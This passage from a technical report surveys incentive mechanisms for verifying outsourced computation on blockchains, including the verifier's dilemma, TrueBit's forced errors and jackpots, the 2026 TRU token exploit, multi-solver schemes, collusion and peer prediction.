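The dilemma may matter less in practice than in theory, because some people have their own reasons to check. An exchange that accepts deposits from a rollup has to know its customers' balances, so it may already run the rollup's transactions itself. Comparing the result with the posted claim then takes almost no extra work. In Mamageishvili and Felten's model, the exchange's cost of checking, *C*, is close to zero and its possible loss, *L*, is large, so it would keep checking even if false claims were extremely rare. The company behind a rollup has a similar interest, since a theft could ruin its business.

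It is also possible that nobody has seriously tried to cheat. When Arbitrum's validators needed approval, an attacker had to be one of them or take control of one. OP Mainnet also has a Security Council that, according to Bankless' *Fault Proofs Go Live on OP Mainnet*, can return the system to approved parties if the open system fails or comes under attack. Such restrictions could keep a rollup safe for years even if hardly anyone repeated its computations. Exchanges may also check less than they seem to, because an exchange that buys its data from another company's node instead of running its own verifies nothing itself.

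We can't tell from the absence of disputes which of these explanations is right, because both predict it, as does the game-theoretic model of the dilemma. In Mamageishvili and Felten's example with one verifier, one claim in 1.1 million is false. If a rollup posts one claim an hour, it would post a false one about every 125 years. With twelve verifiers, it would post one every 22 to 34 years. So Arbitrum's first two years would probably have passed without a dispute even if the dilemma had worked exactly as the model describes.

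The same record would result if every validator checked every claim, or if no validator checked anything and nobody cheated. A large theft would show up as missing money, but a lapse in checking leaves no trace if nobody exploits it. Two years without disputes do rule out frequent cheating combined with careful checking. If one claim in 1,000 had been false and the validators had been checking, there would have been about 18 disputes.

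More recent figures on who holds the validator role may not show how many independent checks take place. Anchuri and colleagues point out that one operator can run the transactions once and use the result for many registered accounts. A list of fifty active accounts could represent fifty independent checks or only one. Accounts that one party uses to collect several shares of a reward are called Sybil identities.

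The argument from self-interest is still good for rollups, where a check takes little computing power and its result is useful for other things. It is much weaker for checks that take a lot of it, such as repeating part of an AI training run. The developer already has the result, and the auditor usually has no other use for it.

A more direct test would be to post a false claim on purpose and see who objects. Bitcoin had a similar test by accident in July 2015, when a miner produced an invalid block. TrueBit was supposed to run such tests continually through forced errors, in which a random draw requires a solver to submit a wrong answer.

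### What became of TrueBit

*Bootstrapping a stable computation token* (Teutsch, Mäkelä and Bakshi, August 2019) described how TrueBit would pay its participants. It kept forced errors and proposed a second method to use with them, in which the system selects verifiers at random and pays each an equal share.

TrueBit went live on Ethereum in April 2021. The launch drew more attention to its token, TRU, than to its computations. *Big if TrueBit*, an article on Rekt, a site for anonymous writers, describes buyers who were unsure whether the token on sale was genuine. On 2 May, TRU's price fell from $1.40 to $0.20 within two hours.

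It is unclear whether this network ever used forced errors. Truebit's introduction to the network says that anyone can object to a faulty solution and that a mechanism on the blockchain rewards participants. It doesn't mention forced errors, though it refers readers to the 2017 paper, which describes them. The introduction also describes the solvers as anonymous, but Truebit's *FAQ* tells prospective solvers and verifiers to request access through a contact form, with information about themselves and their reasons for taking part. If the company uses the form to select participants, the network is a poor test of how strangers behave when they check one another's work for pay.

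*Truebit Unchained* (Teutsch, Kattan and Sims, 2024) describes the company's newer service, Truebit Verify, in which a central server sends each task to several randomly chosen computers, called nodes. Each node encrypts its answer before submitting it, so that the others can't copy it, and the server compares the answers. If two nodes disagree, they play a verification game. The winner receives a reward and the loser pays a penalty. Nodes earn money for solving the task, so their income doesn't depend on finding errors, and the design contains no forced errors.

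Truebit Verify became generally available in November 2025. Truebit's *Don't just trust, verify* says that the first network is still available but encourages all its users to move to the new service. The company best known for forced errors therefore now sells a service without them. This doesn't show that forced errors failed, since Truebit may never have used them on a live network.

On 8 January 2026 an attacker stole 8,535 ETH, about $26 million, from the first network. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2026) explains that the cause was an arithmetic error in the contract that sold TRU tokens. The contract could store numbers only up to a fixed maximum, and any count past it started again from zero. The attacker asked to buy about 240 million tokens, roughly 1.5 times as many as existed. They should have cost about 177,000 ETH under the contract's formula, but an intermediate result exceeded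 the maximum and the price came out as zero. The attacker sold the tokens back to the contract for 5,105 ETH, then did the same with other amounts.

This flaw was in a token contract, and it could have been exploited even if TrueBit had never verified a computation. The theft is not evidence against forced errors or the verification game, but it is another reason not to trust a system just because no attack on it has been reported. Cantina's *The Truebit Exploit Explained* (2026) found that the flaw had apparently existed since the launch in April 2021, and found no public audit of the contracts. For almost five years, anyone who noticed the flaw could have taken the contract's reserves at very little cost.

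The theft could still weaken the incentives in the newer service. Nodes in Truebit Verify must lock up a deposit in TRU, which they can lose if they submit wrong answers. Cantina reports that the token's value collapsed completely after the attack, and nodes have little to lose by cheating if their deposits are worthless.

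## How do forced errors work, and what do they cost?

Truebit's current service doesn't use forced errors, so the best guide to them is still the 2017 design. In it, Teutsch and Reitwießner rejected a flat fee for checking, because verifiers can collect it without doing the work. They also rejected a reward for finding errors alone, because it leads back to the verifier's dilemma. Instead, they kept the reward and planted errors for verifiers to find, an idea they credit to Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, and Vlad Zamfir. The design forces an error in about one task in 1,000, and the verifiers who report it share a jackpot.

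### A right answer, a wrong answer and a secret draw

TrueBit has to plant the error without revealing where it is, and without leaving the customer with a wrong answer. Before taking any task, a solver commits to a secret random number by publishing its hash. A task then proceeds as follows:

1. The customer announces the task and pays the solver's fee, plus a tax that goes into the jackpot fund. The network picks one solver from those who apply.
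2. The solver does the computation and publishes the hashes of two answers, one right and one wrong.
3. The network adds its next block, whose hash nobody could have predicted. The solver joins this hash to its secret number and hashes the result. If the outcome falls in the lowest thousandth of possible values, the solver must put forward the wrong answer. Otherwise it puts forward the right one.
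4. Verifiers repeat the computation. Any who disagree with the answer commit to a challenge, in hashed form, before a deadline.
5. If somebody challenges, the solver reveals its secret number, and everyone can work out whether the draw had forced an error.
6. If it had, the solver reveals its other answer, which goes to the customer, and the challengers share the jackpot. If it hadn't, solver and challenger play the verification game.

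A solver who loses the game forfeits its deposit, and the customer gets a refund. At most half of the deposit goes to the challengers. A challenger who loses forfeits its deposit, half to the solver and half to the jackpot fund.

The draw combines the secret number with the block's hash so that only the solver learns the result, and only after it has committed to its two answers. If the draw used only the secret number, the solver would know the result before it took the task, and if it used only the hash, everyone would know the result as soon as the block appeared.

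| Who | Must not know the draw until | What they could do if they knew earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | It has announced the task | Design tasks that trigger a forced error and collect the jackpots |
| Solver | It has committed to both answers | Take only tasks with forced errors |
| Verifiers | They have decided whether to challenge | Check only tasks with forced errors |

Any solver can be randomly assigned a forced error, which addresses Landis's worry that verifiers would check only the few solvers known to make mistakes on purpose. The wrong answer also takes no work to produce. Verifiers see only the answer's hash, so the solver can submit a random string, and verifiers can recognise it as wrong only by computing the right answer, hashing it and comparing the two.

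TrueBit allows only one solver per task because a second solver's answer could reveal a forced error. If two solvers answered and only one had been assigned a forced error, anyone could see that their answers differed. An observer could then challenge both, lose one deposit and win the jackpot without computing anything.

A solver might also try to submit the right answer when it should submit a wrong one. No verifier would object, and the solver could then challenge itself and take the whole jackpot. TrueBit prevents this by making the solver reveal its second answer, which must differ from the first. If verifiers accept the second answer as right, the first must have been wrong.

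### How large must the jackpot be?

Suppose a check costs $100 and, on average, one task in 1,000 contains a forced error. A verifier who checks every task then spends an average of $100,000 for each forced error it finds. If it is the only one to claim the jackpot, the jackpot must be at least $100,000 to cover its costs. This is the cost of a check divided by the error rate, which comes from rearranging the formula for the minimum rate of planted faults, *C*/*R*, to solve for the reward *R*.

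Teutsch and Reitwießner describe the jackpot as "fair compensation for the current task times the forced error rate", which taken literally would be ten cents. They must have meant division, and a later paper by Teutsch and colleagues multiplies the task's difficulty by the reciprocal of the error rate.

The jackpot grows with the difficulty of the task, so that verifiers have no reason to pick only easy ones. To keep the fund from running out, no jackpot may exceed a third of it, so three maximum payouts in a row would still leave about 30%. A $100,000 jackpot requires a fund of at least $300,000, and the fund's size limits how large a task TrueBit can secure. If a check cost $100,000, as re-executing part of an AI training run might, the same error rate would require a jackpot of $100 million and a fund of $300 million.

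The plan was for a philanthropist to start the fund and for the tax to maintain it. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated the tax at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task, so a customer with a $100 task would pay $500 to $5,000 on top of the solver's fee. A lone verifier who collected every jackpot would need only $100 of that per task. The estimate is higher partly because several parties will claim each jackpot, and partly because verifiers may want extra pay for such a rare reward. They expected that the right rate would have to be found by experiment.

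Deposits discourage people from trying to win the jackpot without checking. A verifier who challenged every answer blindly would lose its deposit 999 times for each $100,000 it won, so it would lose money overall if the deposit were above about $100. A solver who always submitted wrong answers and waited for a forced error would lose money in the same way. TrueBit sets the deposits higher than this to cover the cost of a verification game.

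### Why each extra challenger halves the jackpot

If challengers simply split the jackpot equally, a verifier could open more accounts to get a larger share. With ten accounts against one rival, it would take ten elevenths. TrueBit therefore reduces the total as the number of challengers grows. When *k* accounts challenge a forced error, the fund pays out

*J* / 2^(*k*−1)

altogether, where *J* is the full jackpot, and the challengers divide this equally. One challenger receives *J*. Two challengers share *J*/2, so each gets *J*/4. If one of the two opens a second account, the total falls to *J*/4 and its two accounts collect two thirds of that, or *J*/6. The extra account has cost it a third of its income.

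Teutsch and Reitwießner state this rule in two incompatible ways. In their description of the protocol, each challenger receives *J*/2^(*k*−1), but in their analysis of attacks, all the challengers share that amount. Teutsch and colleagues later describe it as a total, which works better. If each account received that amount, a challenger would earn the same from two accounts as from one, and opening the second would halve a rival's income at no cost.

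The solver gets no fee for a task with a forced error, and instead normally challenges its own wrong answer for a share of the jackpot. Every other challenger reduces that share, so the solver has a reason to keep the draw secret. Because the solver also challenges, a lone outside verifier is one of two challengers and receives only *J*/4, so the jackpot has to be $400,000 to cover the verifier's costs.

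With a $100 check and one forced error per 1,000 tasks, the amounts grow quickly:

| Outside verifiers, besides the solver | Total payout | Each challenger's share | Jackpot that covers their costs | Fund that allows this jackpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *J*/2 | *J*/4 | $400,000 | $1.2 million |
| 2 | *J*/4 | *J*/12 | $1.2 million | $3.6 million |
| 3 | *J*/8 | *J*/32 | $3.2 million | $9.6 million |
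| 6 | *J*/64 | *J*/448 | $44.8 million | $134 million |

The last row matters because Teutsch and Reitwießner assume six verifiers per task when they calculate how safe the system is. If all six and the solver claim the jackpot, the fund pays out $700,000, or $700 per task on average, which a tax of 700% would cover. But the fund has to hold $134 million to make that payout. One benefit of the steep rule is that if verifiers leave, those who remain earn much more, which should attract others.

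The jackpot also makes it very profitable to be the only challenger. Teutsch and colleagues describe private tasks, in which the customer publishes only a hash of the input, so nobody else can check the task. A customer who also acts as the solver can submit nonsense, wait for a forced error and collect the full jackpot alone, which is worth *J*/1,000 per task on average. With the jackpot that supports one outside verifier, that average is $400, which is less than even the lowest tax. With the jackpot for three, it is $3,200, so the tax must be above 3,200% to make the trick unprofitable. For six verifiers, the tax must be above 44,800%. So if TrueBit allows private tasks, even its highest estimated tax supports only about three outside verifiers.

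### Driving other verifiers away

An attacker who is willing to give up some jackpot money to get a wrong answer accepted can use the halving rule to drive away honest verifiers. Teutsch and Reitwießner describe an attacker who works as a normal verifier until it finds a forced error, then challenges it from a hundred accounts. This shrinks the payout to almost nothing, and the other verifiers, who had counted on a large reward, stop checking. The attacker can then post its own task, act as the solver and submit a false answer.

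Their defence is a default strategy for verifiers. Each verifier compares the number of active verifiers with the number of tasks to judge whether there is enough money for another verifier, then checks tasks at random and ignores what happened on earlier ones. An attacker therefore can't influence which tasks these verifiers choose. If an attacker holds a sixth of the deposits in a system with six verifiers per task, there are five honest verifiers for every task. With *n* tasks running at once, the chance that all 5*n* of them miss a particular task is (1 − 1/*n*)^(5*n*), which is below *e*⁻⁵, or 0.7%. The attacker is therefore caught more than 99% of the time.

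Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues (2018), in *Arbitrum*, pointed out that a rational verifier wouldn't follow this strategy, because it would earn more by choosing tasks that few others are checking, whatever strategy the others follow. More generally, they found that although the halving rule makes extra accounts unprofitable in a single round, a verifier that competes repeatedly may accept a lower payout now to keep rivals out later.

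Suppose the jackpot is $450,000, which is worth $450 per task on average, and ignore the solver's share. If a check costs $100, a verifier with no rivals earns $350 per task. If a second verifier joins, each earns only $12.50. But if the first verifier always uses two accounts, it earns $125, and a newcomer would get $37.50 before costs, which is less than the check costs. The newcomer stays away, so the first verifier earns far more with two accounts than it would by sharing.

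Kalodner and colleagues proved that every reward rule of this kind has an equilibrium in which one verifier, using several accounts, keeps out all the others. That verifier can then also act as a solver and cheat at will. They don't predict that this will happen, because the repeated game has many other equilibria. They considered diluting the attacker's influence with dummy tasks that look real, but the system would have to pay verifiers for those too. In their simulations, the cost grew in proportion to the number of tasks the attacker could handle at once.

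An attacker may not have to carry out the plan. Teutsch and colleagues describe one who publicly promises to challenge every forced error of a certain type about a hundred times, and advises other verifiers not to bother. The threat costs the attacker little because challenges to a forced error are correct, so it gets all its deposits back. It only needs enough money to make a hundred deposits at once. The threat has less effect on the randomly selected verifiers that Teutsch and colleagues proposed adding, because their pay doesn't depend on how many accounts the attacker has.

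### Attacks on the draw, the second answer and the fund

An addendum to the 2017 paper lists further attacks that readers found, with patches. Zack Lawrence noticed that a solver could publish its secret number early. If the number shows there is no forced error, verifiers know there is no jackpot to win, so they stop checking and the solver can submit a false answer. Under the patch, anyone who reports an early disclosure receives half the solver's deposit, TrueBit destroys the other half, and another solver takes over the task.

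This patch also helps against bribery. Clément Lesaege described a solver who pays miners to throw away any block that doesn't lead to a forced error. The miners can tell which blocks to throw away only if they know the secret number, and once they know it, they can report the solver. The solver loses money by bribing them if the deposit is larger than the solver's expected gain from the jackpot.

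Sina Habibian and Harley Swick found a weakness in the second answer. After a forced error, the customer receives the answer the solver held back, but verifiers can't win a jackpot by challenging it. A solver could therefore make both answers wrong and hope for a forced error. It would lose its deposit whenever there was no forced error, about 999 times out of 1,000, but the jackpot could make up for much of this loss.

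The patch for this changes the scheme more than the others do. The solver hides which of its two answers it is putting forward until the deadline for challenges has passed. Each verifier has to commit to challenging the first answer, the second or both. A verifier who has done the computation knows which answer is wrong, but one who hasn't can only guess. If it challenges the correct answer and the solver has put that one forward, it must play a verification game it will lose.

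The same patch makes it harder to copy other verifiers. Under the original rules, a new commitment was a sign that somebody had found an error. Verifiers could post decoy commitments on other tasks, but a contributor to the forum thread *Truebit-protocol front running vulnerability* calculated that with one decoy for each real challenge, a copier would have to check only two tasks per forced error instead of 1,000. Hiding the real challenge completely would take 999 decoys, which at a dollar each would cost $999 per jackpot. With the patch, every attentive verifier posts a commitment on every task, so a commitment no longer shows where the errors are. Verifiers also keep secret which task they are committing to until the last phase, because an attacker could otherwise fill a task with fake commitments to discourage them.

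Lesaege also described a cartel that repeatedly submits many challenges to forced errors. The fund pays out very little each time and keeps growing, honest verifiers leave, and the cartel finally collects one very large jackpot. The fix is to cap the jackpot at a set amount, however much the fund holds.

A fund can also lose value without an attack. Teutsch and colleagues describe a "jackpot spiral", an idea they credit to Karen Teutsch. If the fund holds a cryptocurrency whose price falls, it can no longer secure the largest tasks. Applications that depend on those tasks stop working, so demand for the currency drops and its price falls further. To avoid this, Teutsch and colleagues replaced the fund with new tokens created for each payout, which spreads the cost over everyone who holds the token.

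### Living on jackpots

Koch and Reitwießner (2018), in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, considered unpredictable income the main drawback of forced errors. Reitwießner also co-wrote the original design. In the $100 example, a verifier that has spent $100,000 on 1,000 checks has a 37% chance of having met no forced errors. After 3,000 checks, the chance is still 5%. The verifier would have to do about 100,000 checks, at a cost of $10 million, to bring the typical variation in its income down to a tenth of the average. Competition makes income even less predictable, because a verifier can't know how many others will share the jackpot.

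Koch and Reitwießner cited prospect theory for the claim that people usually prefer a reliable payment to a riskier one that is higher on average. They expected verifiers to form insurance pools that share jackpots, as Bitcoin miners already do to even out their rewards. Sharing jackpots does no harm as long as every member still does its own checks. But members can save money by sharing results as well, and a pool in which one member checks for all the others provides only one check. If that member is mistaken or dishonest, nobody else in the pool will notice. Koch and Reitwießner saw no way to discourage such pools in TrueBit, and proposed replacing forced errors with a steady fee for several randomly chosen solvers.

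More frequent forced errors would also make verifiers' income steadier. If one task in ten had a forced error, the minimum jackpot for a lone verifier would be $1,000 instead of $100,000, and the average cost per task would stay the same. The customer would still get the right answer every time, so the only harm would be delays and extra blockchain fees. Teutsch and Reitwießner kept errors rare because they feared that frequent ones would tempt the miners who act as referees to interfere.

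Teutsch and colleagues give another reason for keeping forced errors rare. A customer could submit a series of private tasks, each twice as large as the last, until the draw forces an error. The jackpot depends on the size of the last task, so it would more than repay the whole series. At one forced error in 1,000 tasks, this attack is impractical, because the 30th task would cost more than 500 million times as much as the first, and the chance of an error by then would be only 3%. If forced errors were common, the attacker could expect to win while the tasks were still affordable.

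They add that forcing an error on every task would also rule out this attack. There would then be no lottery, and verifiers would earn something each time. This could work only if the solver hides which answer it has put forward, as in the patch above. Otherwise verifiers would know the answer was wrong and could challenge it without checking.

### Fines for those who miss the error

Forced errors can also be used without a jackpot, to catch lazy verifiers instead of rewarding diligent ones. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina, 2024) takes this approach. It studies a type of blockchain in which one participant proposes a block and the others vote on it. If enough of them endorse the block, the network adds it and pays everyone who endorsed it. Participants can avoid the work of checking by endorsing every block unseen.

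The model has three types of participant. Rational ones maximise their own income, altruistic ones always check, and "Byzantine" ones may do anything, because of faulty software or malice. A good rule should keep the rational participants honest even if the designer doesn't know how many participants there are of each type. The ordinary voting system does not do this. Endorsing blocks without checking them is an equilibrium for almost any mix of types. Honest checking is an equilibrium only when the Byzantine participants are exactly one vote short of being able to pass a false block, because every rational participant then knows that its own careless vote would let the block through.

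The first change is to fine anyone who endorses a false block. This gives rational participants a reason to check only if some other participants are saboteurs, called Byzantine, who produce false blocks. If a check costs $100 and the fine is $300,000, at least one in 3,000 participants must be Byzantine. With fewer, a participant who skips the checks is fined so rarely that checking isn't worth the cost.

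The second change removes this dependence. A secret draw occasionally allows the proposer to submit a false block on purpose, as a trap. It later reveals the draw to prove that it was allowed to do this and receives its usual reward, while everyone who endorsed the trap pays the fine. Checking is better than endorsing unseen, whatever the mix of participants, if the share of trap blocks is greater than

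(reward + cost of a check) / fine.

If an endorsement pays $200 and one block in 1,000 is a trap, the fine must be above $300,000. It has to be this high partly to cover the case where so many participants are careless that the false block passes and they collect the reward for it. If the others check and the block fails, any fine above $100,000 is enough. The minimum jackpot for a lone verifier in TrueBit is also $100,000, because in both schemes the money at stake in one rare event has to exceed the cost of a thousand checks.

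TrueBit has to pay out its jackpot, but diligent verifiers never have to pay the fine. They earn a steady $200 per block, and the system needs no jackpot fund. But each of them must put down a deposit large enough to cover the fine, and could lose it through a single honest mistake. Reynouard and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a check always gives the right result.

In a shorter version of the paper, Reynouard and colleagues ask whether rational participants could police one another without fines or traps, for instance by refusing to add blocks for a while after someone endorses a false one. They conclude that this would fail because Byzantine participants could trigger the punishment at will by behaving like free-riders.

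Traps don't prevent a group from letting one member check and tell the others how to vote. Reynouard and colleagues suggest paying part of each fine to whoever reports the offence, so that members can profit by betraying the group. This breaks up the group if its members vote only once. When they vote repeatedly, a member that betrays the group would give up all its future savings for one reward, so it may prefer to stay loyal.

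Participants can also avoid every fine by not voting. If there are too few altruists to pass a block and everyone else stays silent, no block passes, and no single participant can earn anything by starting to check. The designer can't safely punish silence, because a participant who chooses not to vote looks the same as an honest one whose internet connection has failed. Reynouard and colleagues suggest proposing empty blocks when voting stalls, since these take no work to check and could get participants voting again.

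## Can splitting the pay among several solvers replace planted errors?

Planted errors give verifiers something to find, but a customer can also do without verifiers. It can hire several solvers for the same task, compare their answers, and pay them all if the answers agree. Solvers are then paid for doing the task rather than for finding errors, so nobody has to plant any.

The idea is older than blockchains. SETI@home used volunteers' home computers to search radio telescope data for signs of alien life, and rewarded the volunteers only with points on a leaderboard. Even so, somebody released a version of the program that did no computation and sent back bogus results. *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) worked out which payments would keep solvers honest.

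### Fines, shared tasks and bounties

In the simplest version, the customer repeats a random share *t* of the tasks itself. It pays a reward *r* for each answer and charges a fine *f* for each wrong answer it finds. A solver who makes up an answer keeps the reward with probability 1 − *t* and pays the fine with probability *t*, so cheating earns nothing on average if

*f* / *r* ≥ (1 − *t*) / *t*.

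A customer that repeats one task in 20 must therefore be able to fine a cheating solver 19 times the reward, so it can hire only solvers who can afford that fine.

Some answers are easy to guess. If hardly any of the telescope data shows signs of aliens, a solver who always answers "no" will nearly always be right. Belenkiy and colleagues therefore make solvers return, along with the answer, a hash of all the intermediate steps, which they can get only by running the program. The theorem about pass-or-fail reports doesn't rule out this scheme because a lazy solver can't make up the hash the way a lazy verifier can write "Success" without doing anything.

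The customer can avoid most of the checking by giving each task to *m* solvers and repeating it only if their answers disagree. If a share *h* of all solvers is always honest, a cheat shares the task with at least one honest solver with probability 1 − (1 − *h*)^(*m*−1). When 5% are honest and each task goes to two solvers, that probability is 5%, so the fine must again be 19 times the reward. With five solvers per task, the probability rises to 19%, and a fine of 4.4 times the reward is enough.

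If no solvers are reliably honest, there are two equilibria. Suppose a task costs $100 to do and pays $120. If the other solvers do the work, a solver that doesn't will give a different answer and be fined, so it does the work too. But if the others all submit the same made-up answer, it can submit that answer too and keep the whole $120, while honest work would leave it with $20. Belenkiy and colleagues remove the second equilibrium by offering a bounty to any solver whose correct answer exposes a wrong one. A bounty of $120 raises the honest solver's profit to $140, more than the $120 it would get by submitting the made-up answer. If every solver understands this, nobody cheats and the customer never has to pay the bounty, whereas TrueBit has to keep paying out jackpots even when every solver is honest.

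The customer may not even need to duplicate every task. Khouzani, Pham and Cid, in *Incentive Engineering for Outsourced Computation in the Face of Collusion*, show that with two solvers available it can be enough to duplicate a random share of

*c* / (2*F* + *c*),

where *c* is the cost of doing the task and *F* is the largest fine the customer can collect. For a $100 task and a $1,000 fine, the share is 4.8%. A solver who receives a task then knows there is a one-in-eleven chance that the other solver has it too. Cheating saves $100 of work but puts $1,100 at risk, the fine plus the pay, so it gains nothing on average. The customer spends about $105 per task instead of $200.

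This saving disappears if solvers can find out which tasks are duplicated, because they will then cheat on every task they receive alone. The customer then has to duplicate every task or check the unduplicated ones itself. If solvers can also agree on a false answer, duplication without bounties wastes money because two colluding solvers behave like one. Khouzani and colleagues prove that the customer does better in this case by hiring one solver and checking its work at random.

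### Random solvers instead of forced errors

Clément Lesaege, who found two of the attacks on TrueBit, suggested sharing the reward there too. Lesaege's post on the Ethereum research forum, *Multiparty Interactive Verification*, is mainly about attackers who delay a result by deliberately losing one verification game after another. Lesaege proposed letting everyone solve a task and holding the games between groups of solvers, so that the delay would grow with the square of the logarithm of the number of false accounts instead of in proportion to that number. Lesaege adds in passing that forced errors are no longer needed if solvers share the reward.

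Letting everyone share the reward invites Sybil identities, because one party could compute an answer once and submit it from ten accounts. Koch and Reitwießner have the network choose the solvers instead. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The customer posts a task and decides how many solvers it wants, with a minimum of two.
2. The network picks them at random from the accounts that have put down a deposit and aren't busy.
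3. Each solver does the computation and submits its answer in hashed form. It adds a "proof of independent execution", which should show that it did the work itself.
4. After the deadline, the solvers reveal their answers.
5. If the answers agree, every solver receives the same fee. If they differ, the solvers play verification games until one answer is left, and the losers forfeit their deposits.
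6. Outsiders may also put down a deposit and challenge an answer. A lone successful challenger receives half of what the losers forfeit, and the total shrinks as more challengers join, much as TrueBit's jackpots do.

TrueBit allows only one solver per task because a second answer could reveal a planted error. Without planted errors, this reason for the limit also disappears.

An attacker can get a false answer past the other solvers only if it controls every account the network picks. If it owns *q* of the *n* available accounts and the customer wants *k* solvers, the probability of this is

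(*q* / *n*) × ((*q* − 1) / (*n* − 1)) × … × ((*q* − *k* + 1) / (*n* − *k* + 1)).

An attacker with a sixth of the accounts controls both of two solvers with a probability of at most 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, or 2.8%, and all of three with at most 1/216, or 0.46%. The exact probabilities are slightly lower, because each of the attacker's accounts that is selected leaves it with one fewer for the next selection. With 100 accounts out of 600, they are 2.75% and 0.45%. Under the same assumption about the attacker, Teutsch and Reitwießner's bound for TrueBit was 0.7%, with six verifiers and a solver. Koch and Reitwießner conclude that three solvers are about as safe as those seven participants.

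The comparison makes Koch and Reitwießner's newer protocol look safer than it is, because an attacker can tell when both solvers chosen for a task are its own accounts. It can cheat only on those tasks, about one in 36, and keep its deposit by answering correctly whenever it shares a task with somebody else's account. A cheating solver in TrueBit can't tell whether an honest verifier is checking its work, so it risks its deposit every time it cheats. In Koch and Reitwießner's protocol, only an outside challenger could catch this attacker. Outsiders earn nothing unless there is an error, so they face the verifier's dilemma again.

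The pay is much steadier than jackpots, though, because a randomly chosen solver earns a fee for each task it completes. The customer also knows the price in advance and can choose how much security to buy. If each solver charges $110 for a $100 task, three of them cost $330, plus something for their extra hashing, compared with a TrueBit tax of $500 to $5,000 on top of the solver's fee. Koch and Reitwießner expected steady pay to make insurance pools less attractive, but warned that any pools that formed might be more dangerous than in TrueBit, since fewer outsiders would be checking. They thought only experience could show which protocol was better.

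### Can one solver copy another?

The calculation above assumes that every solver outside the attacker's control does its own work. On a public blockchain, a solver can instead wait for another solver's answer to appear and copy it. *Smart Contracts for Incentivized Outsourcing of Computation* (Küpçü and Safavi-Naini, 2021) shows that this copy attack defeats all earlier schemes with proven guarantees when a program on a blockchain runs them, because those schemes assumed that solvers answer in private. The paper adds two inexpensive ways of checking responses and sets the payments so that the only equilibrium is for both solvers to compute correctly. *Delegate* (Biçer and Küpçü, 2026) prevents copying outright by having solvers commit to their answers before anyone reveals one.

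Koch and Reitwießner have each solver hash its answer together with its own address and a secret number, so that each solver's commitment is different. If solvers hashed only the answer, a copier could submit the same hash as another solver, wait for that solver to reveal its answer, and then reveal the same answer.

This prevents theft, but two solvers may also agree to share an answer. Justin Drake's *Proof of independent execution* (2018) proposes a scheme that should make sharing risky. The solver records the state of the computation at every step, combines each record with its secret, and builds a Merkle tree from the results. Koch and Reitwießner also make the solver reveal one record, selected by the tree's root, so that it can't build a tree of random numbers and prepare a single correct record. A solver who wants somebody else to build the tree has to hand over either its secret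 or a large amount of data. Anyone who learns the secret before the deadline can report it and take half the solver's deposit.

That threat works between strangers but not against one owner with several accounts, because the owner won't report itself. Drake at first thought such an owner would have to repeat the computation for each account, because stamping a stored record with a new secret would take longer than redoing the computation. A commenter asked why the owner couldn't compute each step once and stamp it with all the secrets immediately. Drake conceded the point, which means the proof can't show that two accounts did two computations.

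Producing the proof also takes a lot of computation. Another participant in the discussion, reporting a conversation with Jason Teutsch, noted that verifiers normally run a program in a fast mode that doesn't record intermediate states. The same participant worried about assigning verifiers to tasks, because the scheme then needs an honest verifier among the few it has picked, while TrueBit needs only one anywhere in the world.

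### Paying solvers to betray each other

Two solvers who agree to give the same false answer avoid the work, and a client who only compares answers will pay them both. In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017) tried to make such agreements break down. In their scheme, a client hires two cloud companies, and each company puts down a deposit. If their answers differ, a trusted third party finds out who is right, and the honest company receives the other's deposit, minus costs.

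Suppose the task costs $100, each company is paid $150 and puts down a $1,000 deposit, and settling a dispute costs $100. Two honest companies make $50 each. Two that submit the same made-up answer make $150 each. But if one of them secretly does the work, it makes $950 and its partner loses $1,000. Each company therefore has a strong reason to betray the other, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

The companies can get around this by signing a secret contract with each other. Each locks up another $2,000 and loses it if it doesn't submit the agreed answer. Betrayal now costs a company $1,050 overall, so both stick to the false answer. Dong and colleagues respond with a third contract, between the client and whichever company reports the plot. The informer submits the agreed false answer, so it keeps its $2,000, and the client forgives it and pays it a reward. Because each company expects the other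 to report a plot, neither proposes one. Dong and colleagues proved that honest work without collusion is then the only sequential equilibrium, a stricter version of Nash equilibrium.

Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, replace the trusted third party with a referee who needs very little computing power. Two solvers commit to the answer and to a Merkle root of the whole computation. If these match, both solvers receive ordinary pay. If not, a dispute similar to the verification game decides who is right, and the winner receives much more. Honest work is the only equilibrium as long as the solvers can't make binding promises to each other. This limits the scheme on a blockchain, where solvers could make such a promise through the secret contract that Dong and colleagues describe.

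Koch and Reitwießner rely on betrayal too. They argue that if all the chosen solvers conspire, each does best to challenge the false answer from a second account the others don't know about. Under their own payment rule, this doesn't quite work for two solvers, because a lone challenger receives half of the two forfeited deposits, which only replaces the one it lost as a solver. A traitor would do better to submit the right answer under its own name and challenge only its partner.

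These rewards have no effect if the same person owns both solvers. A client who hires two large competing companies can reasonably rule that out, but a client who uses a network of anonymous accounts can't.

### Scoring verifiers when nobody knows the truth

The schemes above can settle a disagreement by repeating some or all of the work. Peer prediction, a method from economics, is meant for cases where nobody can repeat the work. It pays each person according to how their report compares with someone else's. Zhao and colleagues adapted it for verifiers in *It Takes Two*.

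Rewarding agreement alone would fail, because if every computation is honest, verifiers can all report "nothing wrong" without looking and still agree. Their reports have to vary in a way they can predict only by checking. Zhao and colleagues therefore still plant flags, which are harmless marks in honest work that a verifier can find only by doing the check.

In their numerical example, a quarter of the stages of a computation carry flag A, a quarter carry flag B, and the rest carry none. Each of two verifiers checks a random half of the stages and finds any flags there. If checking one stage costs $100, the payments for each stage are as follows:

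| A verifier reports | The other reports nothing | The other reports flag A | The other reports flag B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +$210 | −$716 | −$716 |
| Flag A | −$154 | +$647 | −$446 |
| Flag B | −$154 | −$446 | +$647 |

A lazy verifier who always reports nothing loses about $22 per stage on average. An honest partner finds a flag in a quarter of the stages, so the lazy verifier pays $716 in those stages and receives $210 in the rest. Always reporting flag A loses more, at $90 per stage.

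An honest verifier who has found nothing is in a better position, because the stage is now less likely to carry a flag. Its partner also finds nothing five times out of six, so the verifier receives $55 on average. Two thirds of these reports are on stages it didn't have to check, so each report costs it only $33 on average and leaves a profit of $22. When a verifier finds flag A, its partner also finds it half the time. The verifier then receives $247 on average and spends $200 on the work in this protocol, so it makes about $47.

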